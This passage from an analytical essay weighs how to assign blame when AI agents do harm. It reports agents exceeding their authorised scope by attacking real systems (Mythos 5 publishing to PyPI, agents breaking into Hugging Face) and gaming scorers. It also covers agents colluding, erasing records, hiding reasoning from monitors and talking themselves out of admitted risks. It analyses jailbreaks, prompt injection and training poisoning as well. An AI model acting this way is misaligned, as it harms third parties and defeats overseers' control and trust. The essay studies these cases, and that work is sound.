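Mythos 5 also had many reasons to think the internet was real. It wrote that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it said that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It never tested this systematically, and when security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs it had received came from real systems, but during the incident it clearly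 stated this in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

In one set of reruns, researchers started from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. In one rerun it wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

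This looks more like recklessness than an honest mistake. If someone sees signs that a gun is real and fires it anyway, when he would have held back only if somebody had told him outright that it was loaded, then believing it was probably a prop is a weak excuse.

Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5 tends to carry on with what it is doing. When researchers reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. If Mythos 5 couldn't easily stop, its excuse would be that it had limited control as well as limited knowledge.

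Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. So the model may have been sincerely mistaken when it did the damage, but only after losing sight of a risk it had acknowledged when it chose the plan. Most writers on excuses would count that as culpable ignorance.

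### Error or lie

Lying means saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. If a model's activations carry the right answer while it writes the wrong one, it may be lying. Jayabahu's Gemma model learned from rewards to give rivals the wrong value of a flag, but its activations still carried the right one. Nobody rewarded Mythos 5 for saying that PyPI was simulated, and the evidence that it represented PyPI as real is much weaker.

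Anthropic used two tools to look for it. One measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The other tool describes activations in English, as the verbalizer used on Claude Mythos Preview did. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that it was real. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the tool described a real one that had loaded.

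"Real" in such a description could mean only that the page was working, and the tool sometimes makes things up. The 19% would be more informative if we knew how often the tool writes "real" about plainly fictional pages. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves. Even if the results are right, sounding certain despite having doubts is usually overconfidence, and the researchers found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

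The AI's answers to questions give more reason for suspicion. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers said the answer was a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% or less, and called the first figure "a lazy hedge".

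The model might be sincere in two answers that contradict each other, although Anthropic says at least one can't be an honest report of its beliefs. People who feel challenged often talk themselves into a firmer opinion, and they can be sincere both before and after. The effect of privacy is harder to reconcile with sincerity, though Anthropic says it isn't large.

Self-deception may be a better description than lying. A father who won't believe that his son steals, despite the missing money, holds a false belief because he wants it to be true. His belief is sincere, but it is a poor excuse for leaving his son in charge of the till. The model's reasoning can also mislead others. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

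### Putting numbers on the deleted records

The bookkeeping firm can use a simple calculation to combine the results of a probe and a rerun. Suppose it has ruled out a hidden instruction and a garbled listing, and puts the odds that the agent knew, rather than made a mistake, at 3 to 4. (The numbers here are invented.) In 700 such cases, 300 agents would have known and 400 would have been mistaken, so the firm starts out 43% confident that its agent knew.

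Researchers then apply a probe for "live system", which fires in 90% of runs where the agent knows the system is live and 20% of runs where it is mistaken. The probe fires for this run. It would have fired in 270 of the 300 knowing cases and 80 of the 400 mistaken ones, so the firm should now be 77% confident that the agent knew. If the probe fired in 50% of mistaken runs, perhaps because the word "live" in a listing is enough to trigger it, the firm should be only 57% confident.

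Next, the firm reruns the task and tells the agent plainly that the system is live. Suppose that 10% of knowing agents and 90% of mistaken ones would then refrain from deleting the folder, and that this agent refrains. With the better probe, 27 of the 270 knowing agents and 72 of the 80 mistaken ones would refrain, so the chance that this agent knew is 27 out of 99, or about 27%.

| Evidence | Confidence that the agent knew, with the better probe | With the worse probe |
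|---|---|---|
| Before either test | 43% | 43% |
| The probe fires | 77% | 57% |
| The probe fires and the agent refrains | 27% | 13% |

The rerun is stronger evidence than the probe. An agent that was mistaken is nine times as likely to refrain in the rerun as one that knew, while even the better probe is only four and a half times as likely to fire for an agent that knew as for one that was mistaken.

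This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent within each kind of agent. That means assuming that mistaken agents that set off the probe are just as likely to refrain as mistaken agents that don't, and the same for knowing agents. This could easily be false. Some mistaken agents may register the word "live" without using it, and these might both set off the probe and ignore the warning. If all 40 of the mistaken agents that ignore the warning were among the 80 that set off the probe, only 40 of those 80 would refrain, and the firm should be 40% confident that its agent knew.

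The assumption that 10% of knowing agents would refrain may also be wrong. A knowing agent might refrain because the warning makes it suspect a test, or because it cares about live records only when someone mentions them. Mythos 5 often ignored strong hints that the host was real, but gave up its original route when told so outright. If 40% of knowing agents would refrain, the final figure with the better probe would be 60%.

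An interpretivist and a representationalist can accept the same calculation and still disagree about what to do next. If many varied reruns pointed to a mix-up, the interpretivist would conclude that the probe's reading was wrong. The representationalist would want to know whether the reruns used the same process as the original run. They might go back to thinking that the agent knew if the "live" state had influenced its other decisions that afternoon. A court deciding on compensation needn't settle the matter, and someone who thinks an AI can't be blamed will use the result only to decide what to fix.

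### When the developer mislabelled the environment

Anthropic gave its models a false belief at the start by writing in the prompt that there was no internet access. It also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Likewise, if the bookkeeping firm's staff had labelled the live folder "test copy", they would have made the first mistake.

Devitt warns that armies may "cook" good soldiers by putting them in situations where they can hardly make good decisions. Something like this happened to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, in a fourth incident that Anthropic found only in August. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised this and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. During the task, it broke into a third party's machine, and in only 1% of its reasoning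 steps did it consider that its targets might be unrelated to the exercise. The internal research model also seems to have lacked a way out, since it always quit within four turns of losing its target when researchers let it do so without penalty.

A false label explains why an agent first held a false belief, but not why the agent kept believing it. An agent that reads a garbled listing may have no other evidence, but Mythos 5 had hundreds of signs that its label was wrong. Anthropic's error is therefore a much better excuse for the model's first actions on the internet than for its publishing the package.

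Anthropic may be partly to blame even for the way Mythos 5 kept to its belief. Many of the model's training tasks took place on mock websites, where it was right to conclude that the situation wasn't real. Anthropic also trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without these exercises, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

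If the model can be blamed, none of this has to reduce its share of the blame. Legally, only the companies could be held responsible. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently for now. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because a company would have to be at least reckless. He describes recklessness as being substantially certain that the crime would occur, which is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge.

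A civil claim for negligence seems more promising. Anthropic accepts that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring during them would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is not an admission of liability. An adviser at the security company KnowBe4 argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that a "misconfiguration" may be evidence that a company breached its duty of care, even though the word sounds like bad luck. A company could once have replied that nobody had foreseen such an accident, but Calo thinks showing it was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

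## When an AI was manipulated or malfunctioned

The bookkeeping firm also has to consider whether an outsider hid an instruction in a document that the agent read, or whether faulty software garbled the file listing. Either would at least partly excuse a human clerk, but it is harder to say how far either would excuse a machine, because nearly all of its tendencies come from its developer.

### Hallevy's defences

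In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law, argued that an AI which meets all the requirements of an offence has no general exemption from criminal liability. He set the mental requirements low enough that he thought machines could meet them, defining knowledge as taking in and understanding facts, and intent as having a goal. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), he accepted that perhaps machines should not be held criminally liable, but thought their liability was an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

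If machines can satisfy the mental element this easily, their defences matter a great deal. Hallevy discusses them briefly in an article that Müslüm Fincan translated into Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). He asks whether an algorithm could plead insanity if a malfunction had corrupted its ability to analyse information, but leaves the question open. He also compares the effect of a computer virus on an AI's operating system to the effect of alcohol or drugs on a person.

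The insanity comparison works for some faults. US federal law accepts the insanity defence if a severe mental disease or defect left the defendant unable to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts. Damage to a model's weights could have a similar effect if it left the agent unable to tell what any of its commands did. But if an agent believes a garbled listing, the agent has only made a reasonable mistake, which is nothing like insanity.

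The comparison with intoxication works if a virus changes how the model processes information, for example by making it less cautious. Criminal law treats people who chose to drink more harshly than people whose drinks somebody spiked, and an infected AI usually resembles the second group. But if the malware steals the agent's password and sends the delete command itself, the model needs no excuse because it did nothing.

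### Deceit, overriding and altered training

An outsider could try to get the agent to delete the records in any of three ways. He could deceive the agent, perhaps with a planted note saying the live folder is a test copy. He could use a jailbreak to override its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Or he could tamper with its training data so the model learned to treat clients' records as worthless.

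An agent that was deceived has the excuse of mistake, and the firm can blame whoever deceived it. Many prompt injections work by deceit. The manager's orders and the contents of documents all reach the model as text, so a line in a document can pass for an order from the manager. Hallevy thinks that a police AI that obeys an order to make an unlawful arrest isn't liable unless the order was plainly unlawful, and that the same is true of a human officer. By this standard, an agent that mistook the hidden line for the manager's order would have a good excuse for deleting some temporary files, but a poor one for deleting every client's records and hiding the evidence.

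However, an agent might recognise that the hidden line came from an outsider and follow it anyway. The firm therefore cannot conclude that the agent has an excuse just because the instruction arrived by prompt injection.

When a jailbreak overrides a model's refusal, the closest legal excuse is duress. The Model Penal Code excuses someone who gave in to force, or a threat of force, that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint knows what he is doing and would normally refuse. A jailbroken model may be like the clerk in both respects, but most jailbreaks don't threaten the model. If a jailbreak works without giving the model any reason to comply, it is more like drugging or hypnotising someone than threatening them.

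### Recognising harm without refusing

Experiments can partly answer whether a jailbroken model still detects that a request is harmful. Earlier researchers had found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal, and many assumed that it also represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three fairly small open models, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model from Alibaba.

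The researchers examined the model's activations at the end of the user's request and again just before the model began its answer. At each point, they calculated the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared these averages with the activations for requests the model had handled wrongly. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the answer they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier activations therefore seemed to reflect whether the request was harmful, and the later ones whether the model would refuse it.

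Steering gave stronger evidence that the two directions were different. Pushing the activations for a harmless request towards either "harmful" or "refuse" could make a model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show a difference. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". If the request is about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Steering towards "harmful" tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering towards "refuse" generally left it at "No".

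They also calculated a harm score, which is positive if a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. The table shows how often successful jailbreaks still had a positive score.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a computer-generated string of text | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Puts the request inside a prepared script | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
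| Rewords the request persuasively | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |

Some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful, and persuasion often makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Llama 3 and Qwen 2 also mistakenly accepted some plainly harmful requests that involved no jailbreak, and they had internally represented more than 40% of these as harmless.

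The exact percentages depend on treating zero as the dividing line, and Zhao and colleagues say the true boundary may lie elsewhere. The experiments also tested single typed requests, not agents working for hours on a company's server. A high score shows that a request resembles others that people have labelled harmful, which a model could detect without understanding why harming people is wrong.

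### Whether recognising the harm removes the excuse

If a model registered the harm, any excuse has to be about control, not ignorance.

English law faced a similar problem in *R v Kingston* (1994), where a man who had committed a sexual assault said that a blackmailer had secretly drugged him first. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the drug might have removed his normal inhibition and he wasn't to blame for taking it. The House of Lords restored the conviction, holding that an intention formed under the influence of a drug is still an intention. On this approach, a model that recognised the harm and deliberately went ahead would have no defence, even if a jailbreak had weakened its refusal.

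The Court of Appeal's view seems fairer as an account of blame, at least if the drug was so strong that hardly anyone could have resisted it. A jailbroken model may also have a better excuse than Kingston. The drug released a desire he already had, but a jailbreak may release only a model's general tendency to do what people ask. If so, the model's compliance shows too little concern for the victim, but no wish to harm anyone.

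The excuse also depends on how the jailbreak worked. If a meaningless string of text switched off the model's refusal, the model had no argument to consider or reject, so it was in much the same position as someone who was drugged. If the attacker gave it a bad reason to comply, such as a claim that the request was for a novel, and it accepted this while still registering the harm, it is more like a clerk who lets a colleague talk him into fraud. We would blame the clerk, though perhaps less than the colleague. If persuasion made the request seem harmless, the excuse is again that the model was mistaken, and its strength depends on how convincing the attacker was.

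All this assumes that recognising harm normally leads a model to refuse. Steering harmless requests towards "harmful" made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, but had much less effect on the other two models. In those models, the connection between recognising harm and refusing may have been weak before any attack, in which case it would be misleading to say that a jailbreak overrode the model's conscience.

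An interpretivist can accept most of this but would want to know whether the harm score predicts other behaviour, such as warning the user or asking whether he is sure. If it predicted only the answer to one question about harm, she could reasonably doubt that the model had recognised the harm in any sense that matters for blame. A representationalist would be more impressed by the steering results, because they suggest that the model uses this information to judge whether a request is harmful.

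### Installed values

Altered training is the hardest kind of manipulation to assess. Suppose a saboteur trained the office agent to regard clients' records as worthless, and it then deleted them. It would have made no mistake about the folder, and it would have acted on its values. If it is excused because somebody else gave it those values, every model that a developer trains has the same excuse.

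To explore this problem, the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, and Chuck, a killer who worked hard when he was young to get rid of his own scruples. One night, brainwashers replace Sally's values with values like Chuck's, and the next day she kills a neighbour without misgivings. Mele thinks Chuck is to blame for his murders but Sally isn't to blame for hers, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life.

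Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that nobody is to blame, in the ordinary sense, for actions determined by causes beyond their control. In each case, a man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his reasoning as he decides. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, he got this tendency from a strict upbringing that he was too young to resist. In the last, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Plum satisfies the usual conditions for blame in every case, including responding to reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't to blame in the first case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ enough for him to become blameworthy in the later one, so he isn't to blame in the last case either.

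A model's training looks a lot like what happens to Plum in Pereboom's second case. If Pereboom is right, the poisoned agent isn't to blame, and neither is any other AI whose training and input determined what it did. But the argument applies to human beings too, so it doesn't justify blaming the clerk while excusing the AI.

Michael McKenna resists the argument differently, by holding that if Plum satisfies all the conditions for blame, we should doubt the intuition that manipulation excuses him. On this view, both the poisoned agent and the saboteur could be to blame for the deletion.

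Mele's account offers a way to distinguish the saboteur from the developer. The saboteur replaced values that a working model already had, while the developer's original training had no earlier values to bypass. This makes the poisoned agent more like Sally, and an ordinary model more like a child acquiring values for the first time. But developers often retrain finished models. If an official update turned a careful agent into a reckless one, it would bypass the earlier values as thoroughly as sabotage, so the developer's good intentions shouldn't weaken the agent's excuse.

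Sally still has her old memories, body and relationships after the change, so she is more clearly the same individual than a retrained model is. If the retrained model is a new agent, it never had any other values, so Mele's reason for excusing Sally doesn't apply to it.

Some altered training doesn't seem to change a model's values in this way. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. The training had apparently weakened their refusal and left their recognition of harm intact, so these models resemble the drugged man more than Sally. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a hidden trigger phrase is like someone acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. The firm would have better reason to think a saboteur had changed the agent's values if the agent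 also began to neglect clients' interests in its other work, such as drafting emails and planning backups.

### Faults and traits

Strictly, an AI agent malfunctions only when it fails to work as built. If it does damage while working as its developers trained it, it hasn't malfunctioned, though a developer may say it has. The difference matters in court as well as for blame, because European product law lets judges presume that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctioned.

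The distinction is easy to apply to ordinary software. The program that lists the server's files is specified to show their correct names, so it has malfunctioned if it gets a folder's name wrong. A language model has no comparable specification for each response. If any departure from what its developers wanted counted as a malfunction, a model could have faults but never a bad character. But if only departures from what the model's weights compute counted, almost nothing except broken hardware would qualify.

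When assigning blame, it is better to ask whether the behaviour serves any aim the system pursues elsewhere, and whether it changes when the reasons for it change. Behaviour that does neither is probably a fault, while behaviour that does both is probably a trait, even if nobody wanted the system to have it.

When a model receives corrupted input, the fault lies outside the model. It may lie in the scaffolding, the software that passes information to and from the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of a scaffolding problem in which a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it can't see all the error messages. In the case of the garbled listing, too, the agent as a whole malfunctioned, but the model responded sensibly to what it received, so the model's excuse is mistake.

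Language models also sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. A model chooses each word based on the text so far, so every repetition can make another more likely. The office agent might delete thirty temporary folders in a row, then keep issuing the same command down the list until it deleted the client's records. This tendency comes from the model's own weights, but that doesn't by itself make it a character trait, just as an epileptic seizure comes from a person's own brain without expressing his character. If the agent would have kept deleting after it had freed enough disk space, and regardless of what the folders contained, the loop was a malfunction.

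Reward-seeking is different. Suppose that during training, the developer's faulty scoring program gave the agent credit for every gigabyte it deleted, including data that users needed, so the agent learned to delete whatever was largest. That tendency is still a trait, because it serves an aim and the agent adapts its methods to achieve it. Similarly, we might trace a man's dishonesty to a school that accidentally rewarded cheating, but we wouldn't say that he malfunctioned whenever he cheated.

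In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which then became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought the problem might have come from combining several changes to the model's training, each of which had seemed beneficial. Nothing in the model had broken. In an example from Chocron and colleagues that doesn't require unusual training, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that making customers feel guilty is effective, and its messages gradually escalate to harassment. The company doesn't intend this, but the agent is succeeding at the task it was given.

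If reward-seeking is a trait of the agent, the developer can't dismiss the deletion as a breakdown. The agent will probably do the same thing again unless someone changes its training or restricts what it can do. Whether the agent is to blame for the trait is still an open question, because training installed the agent's values.

### Telling the excuses apart

The firm would look for different evidence of each explanation.

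| Explanation | Signs in behaviour and logs | Signs inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deceived it | It stops when it learns the truth | The harm doesn't register |
| Someone overrode its refusal | It refuses the same request without the jailbreak | The harm registers, but the refusal signal is weak |
| Someone altered its training | It behaves unlike earlier versions, or misbehaves only after a trigger | Its weights differ from those of a clean copy |
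| Its input was corrupt | It acts sensibly on what reached it | Its activations fit the corrupt text |
| It was stuck in a loop | It repeats commands that no longer serve its task | The earlier repetitions drive the next command |
| It was seeking reward | It finds new ways to raise its score when the old ones fail | Information about scoring affects its choices |

Behaviour and logs are often sufficient to tell whether an AI was manipulated or malfunctioned. A long series of identical commands, for example, would suggest a loop. To distinguish a loop from an attempt to free up as much space as possible, the firm could rerun the task with a much larger folder further down the list. An agent trying to free up space should go to that folder first, while one in a loop should carry on in order.

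Reward-seeking may be visible in the model's chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping some tests. They also report that penalising models for reasoning about such tricks can lead them to hide what they are doing. After such training, a chain of thought that shows no sign of cheating is only weak evidence that the agent isn't cheating. If the agent also behaves well whenever it might be under observation, the firm may need internal evidence to find out what its goal is.

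Internal evidence is most useful for telling whether an agent was deceived or had its refusal overridden. Suppose the document contained both a false claim that the folder was expendable and text designed to weaken the agent's refusal. Removing the whole passage would stop the deletion whichever part had caused it. The firm could remove one part at a time, but if either part alone was enough to cause the deletion in reruns, the firm still wouldn't know whether the agent had recognised the harm in the original run. If the firm stopped the run and asked the agent about the harm, the same passage would influence the answer, and the question might make the agent more cautious. A harm score from a replay of the original input doesn't depend on the agent's answer. If the score was reliable for this agent, it could show whether the agent had registered the deletion as harmful just before issuing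 the command.

To find out who gave a model its tendencies, the firm would need records of who supplied the training data and who changed it. The model's behaviour and activations cannot show this, because a saboteur's poisoned examples and a developer's carelessly chosen ones might produce exactly the same weights.

### Who answers for the manipulation

If an outsider planted the instruction, the outsider is the most obvious person to blame. Hallevy treats someone who uses an AI as a mere instrument as if they had committed the crime themselves, just as the law already treats someone who uses a child to commit a crime. His example is a programmer who places a robot in a factory and programs it to burn the building down at night. In his view, a robot used this way is legally no different from a burglar's screwdriver.

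People seem to judge such cases similarly. In one of the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame at about 87 out of 100 on average, and the AI's at 47. When the user told the AI only to make money, and it chose hacking on its own, the user's average fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. A hidden instruction that gives the exact command is more like the first case, while one such as "make sure this client can't send any invoices", which leaves the agent to choose the means, is more like the second.

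Even when an outsider is guilty, Hallevy would also hold programmers and users liable for an offence they didn't intend if it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did and they should have foreseen it. His example is an autopilot whose programmer told it to protect its mission without limiting harm to people. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him. Hallevy thinks the programmer is guilty of negligent homicide.

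By now, anyone who deploys an agent should foresee prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers used instructions in an email to extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. They point out that such attacks usually have more than one cause, such as a malicious web page and a system that doesn't filter what the agent reads. A firm that lets its agent read strangers' documents and delete clients' records without confirmation has exposed itself to a well-known attack. If the developer knew that its model was unusually easy to hijack and didn't warn the firm, it shares the fault.

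Similar reasoning applies to malfunctions. A man had an epileptic seizure while driving alone, and his car killed four children. In 1956, New York's highest court held that he could be guilty of criminal negligence because he had known he was prone to seizures. He may have been to blame for choosing to drive, though not for losing control. Likewise, when an agent gets stuck in a loop, the malfunction excuses the agent but not the firm if the firm knew this sometimes happened and set no limit on repeated commands.

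If agents can be blamed at all, an agent could also be at fault for failing to resist manipulation. A clerk who was trained to spot fraudulent emails and still pays an obviously fake invoice is careless. The firm could apply Hart's test for negligence again by rerunning the agent up to the point just after it read the hidden line, then asking it who wrote the line. If the agent reliably says that the line came from the document, not the manager, it had the capacity to notice the trick and didn't use it. If it can't tell the document's text from the manager's instructions, the fault lies with the people who gave it a job that required it to. The Model Penal Code denies the defence of duress to people who recklessly put themselves in situations where threats were likely, but an agent doesn't choose where it works.

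If the file listing was garbled, the company that made the listing software may be the most responsible, and Hallevy's models could easily miss it. In *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability*, Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) imagine a self-driving car that kills a widow. One company employs 2,000 programmers to write the car's software, and another, known for cutting corners on safety, builds the hardware. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam object that Hallevy's models don't cover the hardware company, and that it would be very hard to trace the fault to any one programmer. The company that made the listing software is in a similar position to the hardware company, since it neither programmed the agent nor used it. The bookkeeping firm might still be able to sue it for negligence.

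## What investigators relied on after the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI faced the bookkeeping firm's problem on a larger scale in July 2026, when it had to explain why about 700 of its agents had spent days attacking the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside attempt to determine what those agents knew and wanted.

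The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, most of which were about ways to cheat.

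Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's chain of thought, many of them millions of words long. They also had copies of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators don't appear to have used any internal evidence. METR describes no probes, steering or examination of activations. The investigators also couldn't rerun most of the agents, because about 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore had to rely on what the agents had left in writing.

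### Did the agents know that the attack was out of scope?

Under its instructions, each agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else. The investigators had another AI model search 10 to 30 randomly chosen transcripts for evidence that the agents understood they were breaking the rules, and it found plenty. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

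This attribution would have been weaker if the transcripts had shown agents deciding that Hugging Face was simulated, as some of Anthropic's models decided about their targets, or that somebody had authorised the attack. The second possibility is harder to dismiss. METR thinks the agents may have taken requests and assignments from one another as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. One agent reasoned that it was free to see what some credentials gave access to because the other agents hadn't prohibited it. It may have thought that the group could give permission.

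The sample was also small. If none of 30 randomly chosen agents thought the attack was permitted, the true share who thought so is probably below 10%, which could still mean up to 70 of the 700 agents. If the sample contained only 10 agents, the share could be as high as 26%. The investigators also drew the sample from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it may not have been typical of the attackers. The evidence supports the claim that most of the agents knew the attack wasn't permitted, but to blame a particular agent, someone would have to read that agent's transcript.

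A few agents acted on thoughts such as "this is out of scope", which suggests that they weren't writing them only out of habit, as a model trained to mention ethics might. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, using an account it had found on a system the agents had broken into. An agent vetoed this plan because it would have meant manipulating a real person. The same agent had found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

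Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so these exceptions suggest the others could have held back too. That makes ignorance or incapacity a poor excuse for them.

METR also says that the agents realised the attack was unethical. The evidence for this is weaker, because the transcripts show agents sometimes asking whether it was ethical, which they could do without reaching an answer. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

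### Did they mainly want to understand the scorer?

The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* in July, had said that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions.

Either explanation could account for breaking into private datasets, so the investigators relied heavily on what the agents had written. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave.

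| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

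The average agent had between three and four of these reasons. As Davidson pointed out, having a reason for doing something isn't the same as doing it for that reason. When the model was limited to one primary motive per agent, it classified the motive as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had judged them. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

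What the agents could already do, and what they believed, is better evidence. Within hours of starting to share messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they thought the scorer would reject a flag obtained this way, and many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They therefore had no need to break in to get the flags, but they might have done so to find out whether using them would be detected.

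It would have counted against the attribution if most of the attackers had been working on solvable tasks and had stopped once they found a solution. A more direct test would be to give the agents the scorer's code before they start. If they attacked Hugging Face just as often, understanding the scorer was probably not their main motive. But this test would require running the model that OpenAI had deactivated.

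Some of the agents may not have had anything as definite as a main motive. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped that something interesting would turn up. An interpretivist might say there is no fact about which of several vague hopes such an agent acted on.

Whether the agents were trying to steal answers or to get a pass on impossible tasks matters more for preventing another attack than for blame, because tricking the scorer is no better than stealing answers. In the first case, OpenAI could guard the answers better. In the second, it would probably help more to let agents report that a task is impossible.

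### Did they believe that someone would check their transcripts?

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that scoring would include a check of their transcripts to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. But OpenAI hadn't included such a check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

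This is the best supported of the three attributions, because the agents' behaviour would make little sense without it. They had the right flags and spent days looking for ways to make them look legitimate. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they thought the scorer would find the place in the transcript where the flag first appeared. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Poisoned agents were especially keen to erase parts of their records, and other agents urged them to join risky experiments, arguing that they had no score left to lose.

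The investigators had 1,200 agents in slightly different positions, so they could compare agents that had seen their flags with agents that hadn't. This partly made up for the lack of reruns. If the agents hadn't believed in the check, seeing the flag early should have made no difference to their behaviour. If many had submitted their flags immediately, that would also have counted against attributing the belief to them.

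The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though anyone who read the full transcripts would have seen their plans to cheat. METR isn't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have come to believe, through training, that the scorer would check their actions but not their chains of thought.

This false belief doesn't excuse the act, though false beliefs often do. If a burglar cuts the wires of an alarm that was never connected, his mistake helps show what he was trying to do. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never humans.

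### The model that read the transcripts

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 of computing credits supplied by OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

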